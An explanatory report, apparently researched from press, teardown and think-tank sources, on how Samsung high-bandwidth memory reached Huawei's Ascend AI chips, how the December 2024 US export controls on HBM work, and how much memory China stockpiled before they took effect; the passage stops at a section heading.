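# Samsung memory in Huawei's Ascend AI chips and China's stockpiling before the December 2024 export controls

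## Huawei's Ascend chips, the memory they need and the US rules on selling it

Ascend is a line of chips that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs for training and running large AI models in data centres. Huawei is China's leading designer of such chips. Most Ascend chips depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese firms have only recently begun to make in quantity. Much of the HBM Huawei has used came from Samsung, a South Korean company. US export rules have restricted sales of chips to Huawei since 2020 and sales of HBM to all of China since December 2024. This raises the questions of how Samsung's memory got into Huawei's chips and whether anyone broke the rules in supplying it.

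### What the memory does

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer stacks several DRAM dies (single pieces of silicon circuitry), runs tiny vertical wires through them, and puts a control die at the bottom. The stack sits beside the processor on an interposer, which Epoch AI, a research institute, describes as usually a passive piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. Conventional memory sits further away and connects to the processor through a circuit board, over far fewer connections. The short distance and thousands of parallel wires give HBM its high bandwidth, the amount of data it can move per second.

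An AI chip needs that bandwidth because its arithmetic units can easily process data faster than memory supplies it. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and sit idle while they wait for data from memory. The computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026).

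Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory and about 3.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to Epoch AI's figures. Reading the whole memory once takes about 40 milliseconds. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) again at each step. If the weights filled the memory, the chip could manage at most about 25 steps a second, however fast its arithmetic. With half the bandwidth, the limit would be about 12. Operators can partly compensate by serving many users in each step, but this doesn't raise the limit on steps per second.

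SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. Grunewald and Akula put their joint share of wafer production at 97%. In *Export Controls and HBM*, the analyst Ray Wang gives mostly commercial reasons for this concentration. SK Hynix developed the first HBM with the US chip designer AMD from 2013, but for years hardly anyone wanted it. Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019 because the market looked too small, and CXMT, China's biggest DRAM maker, skipped the product, probably for the same reason. When large language models created the demand, the three incumbents had experience and CXMT had to start from scratch. At the end of 2024, Wang put CXMT six to eight years behind, since it had only just begun mass production of HBM2, which Samsung started making in 2016. By February 2026, Grunewald and Akula reported that CXMT was skipping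 a generation and aiming to cut its lag to three to four years.

Samsung also had reason to look for buyers in China because it was struggling to qualify its most advanced HBM for Nvidia, the US company that buys the most HBM. According to Wang, China accounted for 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue in 2024, although Chinese AI chips used only about 1% of the world's HBM.

### The Ascend 910B and 910C

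The 910B has one processor die, and the 910C has two in one package with eight stacks of HBM. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs. They expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. At eight stacks each, those 910Cs alone would need 5.2 million stacks.

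The 910C's memory totals give a rough idea of which memory it needs. Split across eight stacks, they come to 16 GB and about 400 GB per second for each stack. This closely matches Samsung's "Flashbolt", an HBM2E part (the generation between HBM2 and HBM3), which AnandTech's *JEDEC Updates HBM2 Memory Standard To 3.2 Gbps* lists at 16 GB and 410 GB per second. It also fits Epoch AI's description of Huawei's Samsung stockpile as largely HBM2E. The generation matters a good deal under the US export rules.

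### The rules before December 2024

In 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which names organisations to which exports need a licence. The listing alone did little to restrict chips made outside the United States. In 2020 the department added a foreign direct product rule for Huawei, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The best-known consequence, described by CSIS, was that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could no longer make chips to Huawei's designs, because its factories relied on US machines. In August 2020 the department widened the rule to cover chips that other companies had designed and Huawei wanted to buy. Samsung and SK Hynix make all their chips with US equipment, so from then on they needed a licence to sell memory to Huawei.

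Other Chinese companies faced no such barrier. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI processors to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later, but neither set of rules included a country-wide control on HBM. CSIS concludes that Chinese firms could still buy "massive volumes" of it. In December 2024, CSIS also wrote that Huawei was getting its HBM from the three big makers, "most notably Samsung", but did not reconcile this with the 2020 restrictions.

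### The rule of 2 December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, introduced the country-wide control in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Its stated reason was that China's home-grown AI chips "rely upon imported HBM" and that cutting the supply would slow them down.

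The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until 31 December. Until then, they could still legally sell HBM to Chinese companies other than Huawei, unless some other restriction applied to the buyer.

The bureau controls HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB per second per square millimetre. This density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area. The bureau chose density over bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. It said that all HBM stacks then in production exceeded the threshold. Another foreign direct product rule, the one for advanced computing, extends the control to stacks made in South Korea.

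An exporter needs a licence to send HBM above the threshold to China. The bureau applies a "presumption of denial" if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, while a foreign company's own operation in China can expect approval. A Chinese firm cannot avoid this by ordering through a subsidiary in, say, Vietnam, because the licence requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

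There is one way to ship without a licence, and it has a second threshold. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, an exporter from the United States or a listed group of partner countries, South Korea among them, may send HBM to China if its density is below 3.3. The conditions are strict:

- The company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and it must not be a company that other rules bar from receiving it. That excludes Huawei.
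- The memory must go straight to the site that will package it with a processor. Sales to distributors do not qualify, and neither does packaging at a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips.
- If the packaging site does not belong to a US or partner-country company, the finished chips must come back to the exporter, who counts the stacks in them. A discrepancy of more than 1% halts further business until the exporter resolves it, and the exporter must report it to the bureau if it cannot.
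- The finished chip must stay below the performance limits for controlled AI processors, with a narrow exemption for some work at US and partner-country packaging sites.

### Where HBM2 and HBM2E fall

Two widely used sources disagree on whether the US controls ban HBM2E. CSIS lists it among the prohibited generations. Patel and colleagues describe the controls as covering "anything more advanced than HBM2E", which would leave HBM2E unrestricted. If they were right, Samsung could have kept selling the memory that the 910C uses to most of China.

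AnandTech's *JEDEC Publishes HBM2 Specification as Samsung Begins Mass Production of Chips* gives HBM2 a bandwidth of 256 GB per second per stack, and SK Hynix's stack an area of 7.75 by 11.87 millimetres, or 91.99 square millimetres. Dividing the bandwidth by the area gives an estimated density of 2.78 GB per second per square millimetre. For Samsung's HBM2E, at 410 GB per second on the same area, the estimate is 4.46.

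The area figure is uncertain because it comes from another company's older product. A larger HBM2E stack would have a lower density. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* also lacked the true areas and used 100 to 125 square millimetres, so the density is worth calculating at both ends of that range.

| Memory | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Density at 92 mm² | Density at 125 mm² | Above 2, so controlled? | Below 3.3, so possibly exempt? |
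|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 2.78 | 2.05 | Yes | Yes |
| HBM2, Samsung's faster version | 307 | 3.34 | 2.46 | Yes | If the stack is larger than about 93 mm² |
| HBM2E, Samsung | 410 | 4.46 | 3.28 | Yes | Only if the stack is larger than about 124 mm² |

HBM2E exceeds the threshold of 2 in either case. A stack would need an area of 205 square millimetres to fall to the threshold, more than twice the area of the SK Hynix part. The bureau also said that every stack in production exceeded the threshold, which rules out an exempt generation. The law firm Covington reads the rule the same way.

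CSIS is right that the rule bars HBM2E, but it puts the threshold in the wrong place. Following The Next Platform's estimates, it treats 3.3 as the point where the country-wide control begins, when 3.3 is only the ceiling of the licence exception. This makes little practical difference for HBM2, which CSIS expected to keep reaching China under tight conditions, as officials told it they intended. Patel and colleagues are wrong about whether the rule bars HBM2E, though their own firm, SemiAnalysis, correctly refers to shipments of it as "banned HBM" in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. The only open question is whether an unusually large HBM2E stack could fall below 3.3, and that would not help Huawei, which cannot use the exception.

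### Memory already joined to a processor

The HBM control covers standalone HBM. Once a stack shares a package with a processor, the bureau treats the two as a single product, and the control no longer applies "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". The rule's technical note contains no test for deciding which function is dominant, but HBM fixed to a logic die that serves only as its control interface still counts as HBM.

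The bureau reasoned that the existing limits on AI processors would catch anything worrying. Those limits are based on "total processing performance", which is twice the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers. A chip that scores 4,800 (300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits) is controlled outright, while one that scores below 1,600 (100 trillion at 16 bits) falls outside the limits. The calculation does not take memory into account.

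That works well against a powerful processor with HBM attached, but a weak processor with a lot of valuable HBM attached can pass both tests. SemiAnalysis reported that suppliers soon put together such a product.

### Three legal situations

Samsung HBM now in China may have been bought legally. Until the end of December 2024, any Chinese company that was not itself restricted could legally buy as much HBM as Samsung would sell, even to stockpile it before the ban, and build it into its own chips.

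Diversion occurs when a permitted customer buys the stack and passes it on to Huawei. Transfers to Huawei have needed a licence since 2020, so the date of the original sale is no defence. US rules also cover a change of end user within one country, so the transfer is covered even if the goods stay in China. Patel and colleagues state that Samsung's Chinese customers "funneled" their stock to Huawei in this way. Samsung's share of the blame would depend largely on what it knew or had reason to know about its customers.

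The remaining possibility is that the stack arrived after 31 December 2024. If it was shipped to a Chinese buyer as standalone HBM, it needed a licence, which the bureau would presumably have refused, unless the shipment met every condition of the exception. If it was attached to a weak processor, the exporter could argue that the HBM control did not apply, at least until someone in China removed the memory. The 2024 rule also affects older stockpiles, because it covers transfers within China. A company that bought its HBM lawfully in November 2024 would need a licence to transfer it to another Chinese firm a year later.

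The memory is the same in all three cases, so analysts who opened a 910C and found Samsung chips could tell who had made them, but not who had bought them or when.

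## Teardowns: whose memory was found inside Ascend chips

The best physical evidence about the memory in Huawei's chips comes from TechInsights, an Ottawa firm that takes electronics apart and sells its findings to the semiconductor industry. On 25 August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had received an Ascend 910C and finished its first analyses of the components. It gave the results to subscribers but did not name any suppliers in the announcement. Bloomberg published the names on 3 October in *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

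TechInsights found Samsung HBM2E in one Ascend 910C and SK Hynix HBM2E in another. HBM2E is the generation that the 910C's memory capacity and bandwidth suggested. TechInsights also concluded that TSMC made the processor dies. Bloomberg mentioned "multiple samples" without giving a total, so the public evidence is at least one chip with Samsung memory and at least one with SK Hynix memory.

### How analysts identify the maker

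Memory packages sometimes carry the maker's name, but often they don't. When TechInsights took apart Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra phone, the memory packages had no outside markings that identified a manufacturer. Analysts can then check the silicon, where chipmakers often leave a name, logo or part number. However, TechInsights' *CXMT CXDB6CCDM-MA G3 8Gb LPDDR4X Memory Floorplan Analysis* describes CXMT memory dies that had no notable markings.

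Circuit layout is much harder to hide. Each maker arranges the memory blocks and their control circuits in its own way, and has its own die dimensions (the unmarked CXMT die measured 4.87 by 9.17 millimetres). Analysts compare these features with those of parts they have already examined. TechInsights matched the working memory in the Pura 70 Ultra to a Samsung part it had first seen in Samsung's own Galaxy S23+ phone.

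An HBM stack takes more work because most of its dies lie underneath others. For *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, TechInsights examined a 12-layer Micron stack from an Nvidia accelerator using methods that included X-rays, cross-sections, electron microscopy and delayering (removing a chip's layers one at a time). Bloomberg did not report which clues TechInsights relied on for the 910C. A mistake about the maker still seems unlikely, since neither Samsung nor SK Hynix disputed the identification in the replies Bloomberg quoted.

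### TSMC's dies and a mistaken date

Views on who made Huawei's processor dies have changed before. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* showed photographs of the 910B's die and described it as allegedly made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Then, in October 2024, TechInsights found TSMC dies in a 910B, as reported in The Korea Times' *TSMC tech in Huawei's AI chips raises questions about 'porous' supply chain* (2024). Both accounts could be right about different chips, because Huawei appears to have used both manufacturers.

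The discovery led to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered identical chips from TSMC, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo After Chip Found* (2024). Bloomberg reported that Sophgo hadn't disclosed its plan to resell the dies to Huawei, that TSMC stopped supplying it and that the US government sanctioned it. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei got about 2.9 million dies this way, while government officials told CSIS it was more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

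Accounts differ on when TSMC made the dies in the 910C. TSMC told Bloomberg that the dies appeared to be the ones "analyzed by this organization in October of 2024" and not a newer design or more recent production. It added, "Shipments and manufacturing of that chip have been halted since then." TSMC also said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

GMX's *Huawei 'powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung'* merges these two statements, so that TSMC dates the wafers to before September 2020 and "since then" refers to 2020 when it should refer to October 2024. The heading of a forum thread, KevinK's *TechInsights Teardown*, gives the same date. But Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* quotes TSMC in the same words as Bloomberg, with October 2024 as the date of the halt.

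The 2020 date also makes little sense because TSMC could hardly have halted shipments in 2024 of a chip it had stopped making four years earlier. In October 2024, Taiwan's economics ministry said nothing had been shipped to the customer since 11 October, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The date matters legally because dies TSMC made for Huawei before September 2020 could have been lawful old stock, whereas Huawei obtained the Sophgo dies by diversion.

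None of this concerns the 910B's memory. TechInsights lists packaging and die analyses of that chip without naming a memory maker, and press coverage focused on TSMC. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identifies the 910B's memory as HBM2E, but several companies made that type. The public case for Samsung memory in the 910B therefore rests on trade reporting and estimates.

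### What the memory makers replied

SK Hynix told Bloomberg that it "ceased all transactions with Huawei after the restrictions were placed in 2020". Samsung said it "continues to strictly comply" with US export rules and has no business relationships with the entities they cover. Huawei did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, which came during a week-long holiday in China. A year earlier, after the 910B finding, Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the US rule change took effect, according to the Taipei Times.

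Both Korean replies concern direct dealings with Huawei, so they could be true even if Huawei has the memory. If Samsung sold HBM2E to an unrestricted Chinese company in 2023 and that company passed it on, Samsung could still truthfully say that it had no business relationship with Huawei. Similarly, TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, yet Huawei obtained millions of TSMC dies through Sophgo.

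Samsung's reply is also in the present tense, so it doesn't cover the period before the restrictions. Bloomberg concluded that it was unclear when and how Huawei had obtained either company's memory.

### When the memory could have reached Huawei

Samsung announced its 16 GB HBM2E stack in February 2020 and planned to start volume production in the first half of that year. The restrictions on supplying Huawei took full effect in mid-September, so Huawei could have bought HBM2E directly and lawfully from Samsung for only a few months. It could have bought from SK Hynix, which began volume production in July, for about ten weeks.

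It isn't clear whether Huawei was using HBM2E by then. Tom's Hardware lists four HBM2E stacks in the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made for Huawei before the cut-off, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology treats the 910B as the first Ascend chip to use HBM2E.

Purchases in 2020 are a poor explanation for the 910C as a whole, because the units that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2025 alone would need millions of stacks and Samsung had only just started production in 2020. But the Samsung memory in the teardown sample could still date from 2020, as nothing TechInsights has made public rules that out.

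The latest date the memory could have reached Huawei depends on when TechInsights got the chip. If the Samsung sample was the one it announced in August 2025, Huawei got the memory between early 2020 and that month. That period includes a few months of lawful direct sales, more than four years in which Huawei could have got the memory through another Chinese customer, and almost eight months after exporters had to start complying with the country-wide ban.

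Analysts can sometimes narrow the range a great deal. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* reports that TSMC made Huawei's Kirin 9006C processor, which some people thought SMIC had made on an advanced new process. It dates the packaging to week 35 of 2020, the last full week of August and a little over two weeks before TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. The date makes old stock a convincing explanation.

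A similar date on the outside of a 910C would be less useful, because it would show only when the chip was assembled, and the memory might have been in a warehouse for years before that. Investigators would need a date or lot code from the HBM stack, and then Samsung's sales records to find out who bought that lot. Those records would identify only the first buyer, so tracing a diversion would also require evidence of later sales.

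The type of memory can rule out a purchase before the 2020 cut-off. The Samsung part in the Pura 70 Ultra was LPDDR5X, a low-power phone memory. TechInsights had first seen that part in a phone released in February 2023, so Samsung almost certainly made it after the cut-off. Samsung memory therefore did reach Huawei after the restrictions began, although the teardown can't show whether anyone had a licence for it. The same reasoning doesn't work for HBM2E, because Samsung introduced it before the cut-off.

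### Samsung's share of the memory

The two known chips also can't show how much of Huawei's memory came from Samsung. Even if TechInsights had picked exactly two 910Cs at random from all those Huawei had shipped, and found Samsung memory in one, the 95% confidence interval for the share with Samsung memory would run from about 1% to 99%.

In practice the uncertainty is greater, because a teardown firm examines whatever chips it can get. Huawei may also have used one supplier's memory for a long production run and then switched to another's. If so, two chips made in the same few weeks would be weak evidence of whose memory it used during the rest of the year.

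Epoch AI cites the teardown as evidence that the 910C used memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and the teardown supports that claim. Epoch AI relies on other evidence when it models Huawei's remaining stockpile as Samsung HBM, and any claim that Samsung was Huawei's main supplier also depends on other evidence. The SK Hynix memory in one of the two chips is a reason not to assume that all of Huawei's foreign HBM came from Samsung.

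### The Ascend 950 and Huawei's "own" memory

Huawei says it designed the memory for its 2026 chips, the Ascend 950 series. The 950PR uses HiBL 1.0 memory, and the more powerful 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0. *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (TrendForce, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei has not disclosed where or how the memory is made. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) likewise describes Huawei as shipping its own HBM "without a named source". Huawei could design a memory stack and still buy the DRAM dies inside it from another company.

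As of early December 2026, no public teardown appears to have identified that supplier. SemiAnalysis has opened a teardown lab, but it first examined a Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030, as James (2026) reported in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%*.

Without a teardown, analysts disagree about what kind of memory the 950PR has. Epoch AI suspects it is something closer to LPDDR, possibly from CXMT, and thinks it probably isn't HBM. The chip has the same 128 GB capacity as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, and in a purported photograph the memory modules seem too far from the processor dies for HBM.

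In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) benchmarked a working 950PR and described its memory as HBM, with stack heights that vary between versions of the chip. The monitoring software on their machine also labels the memory HBM, but this is weak evidence because Huawei calls HiBL high-bandwidth memory, and its software would presumably use that label whatever the package contained.

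Huawei has a custom HBM project. It is due to present a design with five bonded layers at a chip conference in February 2027, according to Wang Jing (2026) in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*, published by China's *National Business Daily*. Wang Jing adds that it is unclear whether this design is directly connected to the memory in the 950 series.

A teardown of the 950DT could be more informative than the teardown of the 910C. Epoch AI calculates that the 950DT's bandwidth requires memory of at least the HBM3 generation, which no company was making in 2020. If analysts found Samsung HBM3 in a 950DT, that would mean Huawei obtained it after the restrictions on supplying Huawei began. They would still need a date to tell whether the memory entered China before or after the December 2024 ban.

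## Press reports and shipment estimates: how much Samsung memory China stored before the ban

The public evidence on how much Samsung memory China had and when it arrived comes mostly from unnamed sources and one research firm's shipment estimates. The teardowns couldn't show the amount or the timing.

### The Reuters report of August 2024

On 6 August 2024, almost four months before the United States announced the ban, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung HBM because they expected restrictions. The report, which Dawn published as *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), relied on three unnamed sources. They said that Huawei, Baidu and various start-ups had been buying more since early that year, mostly HBM2E. Tencent and some satellite manufacturers were also buying, and one source said that the chip design start-up Haawking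 had recently ordered HBM from Samsung.

The two most important claims each came from a single source. One was that Huawei used Samsung HBM2E in its Ascend chips, and TechInsights' teardown of a 910C later supported it. The other was that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Other estimates of China's share are closer to Wang's 20%, including those of analysts cited in The Edge Malaysia's *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in 1Q* and the figure in The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*. The estimates may cover different periods, and may differ on whether to count the memory Samsung supplied for the H20, a processor Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

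Reuters did not estimate how many stacks the companies had stored. Some of the purchases may have been for immediate use, since Huawei needed memory for the Ascend chips it shipped in 2024, which SemiAnalysis estimates at about half a million.

### Why the buyers went to Samsung

Chinese companies had few alternatives to Samsung for HBM. Micron had stopped selling it to China in 2023, according to Reuters' sources. SK Hynix had sold all its HBM for 2024 and nearly all of it for 2025, and was shifting production towards HBM3E, the newest generation. Nori Chiou, an investment director in Singapore, told Reuters that American AI companies had already booked the other manufacturers' capacity. Huawei and CXMT were still developing HBM2, which is older than the HBM2E that Chinese chip designers wanted.

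Samsung was still struggling to qualify its newest HBM for Nvidia and needed Chinese customers. Reuters' *Samsung Q1 profit to drop 21% on weak AI chip sales* describes it as "heavily reliant on customers in China looking for less advanced products". HBM2E was two generations behind HBM3E, so Samsung could sell it to Chinese companies without first solving its problems with Nvidia.

Selling to most of these companies was still legal, but supplying Huawei required a licence. Reuters did not explain how Huawei was getting its memory.

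### The estimate of 13 million stacks

The most detailed numbers come from SemiAnalysis. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung had supplied 7 million of those in December 2024, between the rule's announcement and the compliance deadline. The other 1.6 million came from other suppliers or by other routes, and may include shipments after the ban.

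Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.625 million chips, which Patel and colleagues round to 1.6 million. This assumes every chip works. Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, the step that joins the processor dies and the memory. If Huawei loses the memory in failed packages, 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.2 million working chips.

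| Foreign HBM obtained by China, as estimated by SemiAnalysis | Stacks | 910Cs if every package works | 910Cs if 75% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers and routes | 13 million | 1.63 million | 1.22 million |
| Directly from Samsung | 11.4 million | 1.43 million | 1.07 million |
| From Samsung, before the announcement | 4.4 million | 550,000 | 410,000 |
| From Samsung, between announcement and compliance | 7 million | 875,000 | 660,000 |

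The 13 million figure is an estimate of what China bought, which is more than it had in storage when the ban began. Patel and colleagues don't say when their count starts, and Chinese companies had presumably already built some of the memory into chips. Not all of it was available for 910Cs, because Huawei was also making 910Bs and other Chinese companies were buying HBM for their own products.

Still, the last 7 million stacks, if bought in the final weeks, could have covered Huawei's 910C production for all of 2025. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 653,000 910Cs that year, which would take almost exactly 7 million stacks at a packaging yield of 75%.

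### A year's supply, perhaps through shell companies

CSIS had reached a similar conclusion six months earlier in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Its industry sources said Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for at least a full year of planned production. Most of it came from Samsung before the December controls took effect, "potentially via shell companies".

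CSIS did not say how many stacks that was, but it thought Huawei probably had enough HBM for its 2 million or more TSMC dies. Two million dies would make 1 million 910Cs before packaging losses, and those would need 8 million stacks. This is broadly compatible with SemiAnalysis's figure of 13 million for all of China, although CSIS and SemiAnalysis may have shared some sources.

CSIS also wrote that the long wait for the rule gave Huawei "ample time to legally acquire HBM chips". The word "legally" is hard to reconcile with the use of shell companies, because buying for Huawei through a shell company without a licence was diversion even before the country-wide ban. Neither CSIS nor SemiAnalysis estimates what share of the memory Chinese companies bought lawfully for their own use and what share they diverted to Huawei.

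### Testing the 7 million

SemiAnalysis, which sells research to investors, did not disclose enough for outsiders to retrace how it arrived at these numbers. Its charts cite its own analysis and company reports, and part of the article is paywalled. The company also argues in the article for stricter enforcement of the controls, though none of this makes the estimate wrong.

The article is also unclear about when Samsung shipped the stacks. Patel and colleagues first say it shipped the 7 million in the "1-month gap" between the rule's announcement and enforcement, then say it exported as much as it could "in that one quarter". If the 7 million covers October to December, some of the stacks left before BIS announced the rule.

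Grunewald and Akula write that Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million Samsung stacks before the announcement, in addition to the 7 million afterwards. That total of 13 million conflicts with SemiAnalysis's Samsung total of 11.4 million. The most likely explanation is that Grunewald and Akula subtracted 7 million from the total for all suppliers and attributed the whole remainder to Samsung. They also give the same figure of 1.6 million 910Cs, so their figures shouldn't count as a second estimate.

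Samsung's HBM supply is one check on the figure of 7 million stacks. Chiang and Strom's *SK Hynix, Samsung see exports of multi-chip packages fall in January 2025* cites industry observers who put that supply at just over 2 billion "GB" in the fourth quarter of 2024. The unit must be gigabits (eight to a gigabyte), because 2 billion gigabytes would be 125 million stacks of 16 GB. Grunewald and Akula value the 7 million stacks at over $1 billion, or about $140 each. At that price, 125 million stacks would cost about $18 billion, but Samsung's revenue from all types of DRAM that quarter was $11.25 billion, according to TechPowerUp's *Server DRAM and HBM Continue to Drive Growth* (2025).

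Seven million stacks of 16 GB contain about 0.9 billion gigabits, or nearly half of Samsung's supply for the quarter. China could have received that large a share, but the figure is more plausible for the whole quarter than for December alone, because an average month's supply would have been only about 0.7 billion gigabits. To deliver 7 million stacks in December, Samsung would have needed to draw on inventory or hold back deliveries until the end of the quarter. It may have done so, since TrendForce reports that Samsung "only began concentrated HBM shipments toward the end of 2024".

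Samsung told investors that its HBM sales in the fourth quarter were 1.9 times those of the third, according to TrendForce's *Samsung to Supply Enhanced HBM3E by Q1 End* (2025). If that refers to volume, the increase was about 1 billion gigabits, close to the size of the supposed Chinese purchases. However, Samsung had begun mass production of HBM3E in the third quarter and said it expanded supply to makers of AI processors and data centre customers in the fourth. Any growth that came from HBM3E can't be attributed to a surge in HBM2E. Some of the 7 million could instead have been HBM2E that Samsung was already selling to China every quarter.

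Samsung's HBM sales then fell in the first quarter of 2025. In its *Q1 FY2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Samsung Electronics blamed export controls on AI chips and customers who were waiting for an improved version of HBM3E. Ryu Young-ho, an analyst at NH Investment & Securities, told Reuters he estimated that Chinese demand had dropped because customers had bought ahead in the previous quarter. His estimate is the closest to independent evidence of a late rush, though Reuters gives no volume from him. The fall in sales is weaker evidence, because a ban would have reduced sales to China even if nobody had stockpiled.

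Chiang and Strom report that South Korea's exports of multi-chip packages, a category that includes HBM, fell by 62.3% between December and January from the areas where Samsung has its main plants. The fall from SK Hynix's areas was 29.8%. A rush of Samsung memory to China in December would produce this sort of difference.

But exports to Taiwan, where TSMC joins HBM to Nvidia's processors, also fell, by 51.1% (about $1 billion). SK Hynix's total exports fell by only about $550 million. Unless SK Hynix sent much more to other countries in January, much of the drop to Taiwan must have come from other exporters, most likely Samsung. China therefore can't account for all of the 62.3%.

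Annual figures are even less useful. The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) reports that Samsung's sales in China rose by 53.8% in 2024, to 64.93 trillion won. The increase was about $16 billion, so a billion dollars' worth of HBM would be a small part of it. The total also includes phones, televisions and displays. TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix saw strong growth in China in 2024* (2025) attributes the growth to Chinese consumer subsidies and a recovering memory market. The figures in Asia News Network's *South Korea’s chip exports to China slow amid surge in Taiwan shipments* cover all Korean chips and don't separate HBM.

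No one seems to have publicly and independently verified the figure of 7 million stacks. Samsung could have supplied that many in a quarter, and Chinese buyers probably did rush to buy before the deadline. The safest reading is that Samsung sent China several million stacks in late 2024. SemiAnalysis is the only source for a more exact number.

### Months of warning and four weeks to comply

Buyers had a long time to prepare. Grunewald and Akula count nine months of signals before the controls were announced. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that the next US controls would probably cover HBM, and a week later that the package was expected in August. On 27 November, Fortune's *US preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (2024) relayed a report that new rules could come as early as the following Monday. BIS released them that day, 2 December, and gave exporters four more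 weeks to comply with the HBM provisions.

CSIS calls this "an egregious failure with strategic consequences". It compares the US government to one that can't decide whether to launch a surprise attack and compromises by "attacking without the surprise". Huawei's response was predictable, since according to CSIS the company had stockpiled several years' worth of important US chips before the tighter restrictions of 2020. CSIS adds that the United States and its allies have updated their chip controls about once a year, while Chinese companies make large purchases at short notice.

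Delay does benefit sellers, who can collect some revenue before they lose the market. With HBM, little of this benefit went to American companies, since Micron had already left.

The main defence of the delay is that the United States needed its allies. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, South Korea or Europe. For chipmaking equipment, this is a serious argument. Fortune reported that Japan and the Netherlands were resisting US pressure for tougher controls in late 2024. Patel and colleagues write that when allies match US equipment controls six months late or not at all, Chinese companies order years' worth of machines from Japanese suppliers while American suppliers are shut out. In that case, a quick US rule would cost American companies their sales without depriving China of much.

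The argument is weaker for HBM, because US rules can apply directly to both Korean makers. South Korea was not among the 33 countries exempted from the chipmaking equipment controls, and its trade ministry expected the HBM rule to have little effect on Korean companies, according to The Asia Business Daily. BIS put the HBM and equipment controls into one package, but it could probably have issued the HBM control months earlier, without waiting for Japan and the Netherlands to agree on equipment.

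Acting without South Korea's support would still have had a drawback, because US officials need Korean help to trace Samsung's memory after it is sold. Grunewald and Akula acknowledge the trade-off between speed and allies' support but would put speed first.

The effect of a shorter compliance period depends on when the 7 million stacks left Samsung. If they all left after the announcement, immediate compliance could have cut China's total from 13 million to 6 million stacks, enough for 750,000 910Cs before packaging losses. If Samsung shipped them evenly over the quarter, only about 2.3 million left during the compliance period, and China would still have had 10.7 million. Buyers could also have brought their orders forward in response to the November reports, as far as Samsung's supply allowed.

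Immediate compliance with the December rule would have come too late to stop the sale of the 4.4 million stacks that SemiAnalysis thinks Samsung had already sold. To stop more of those sales, BIS would have needed to issue the rule earlier in 2024. But an earlier rule would have made little legal difference to the memory that other companies passed to Huawei, because those transfers already needed a licence. To prevent them, BIS had to find out which of Samsung's customers were making them.

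## Signs of Samsung memory reaching China after the ban, and of shortage

Samsung has needed a licence to send standalone HBM to China since the end of 2024. If the ban is working, Samsung memory should have become scarce there, and Huawei should be making fewer chips than it otherwise could. There are signs of scarcity, but also two accounts of suppliers getting Samsung memory into China by attaching it to unwanted processors.

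### CoAsia and Faraday

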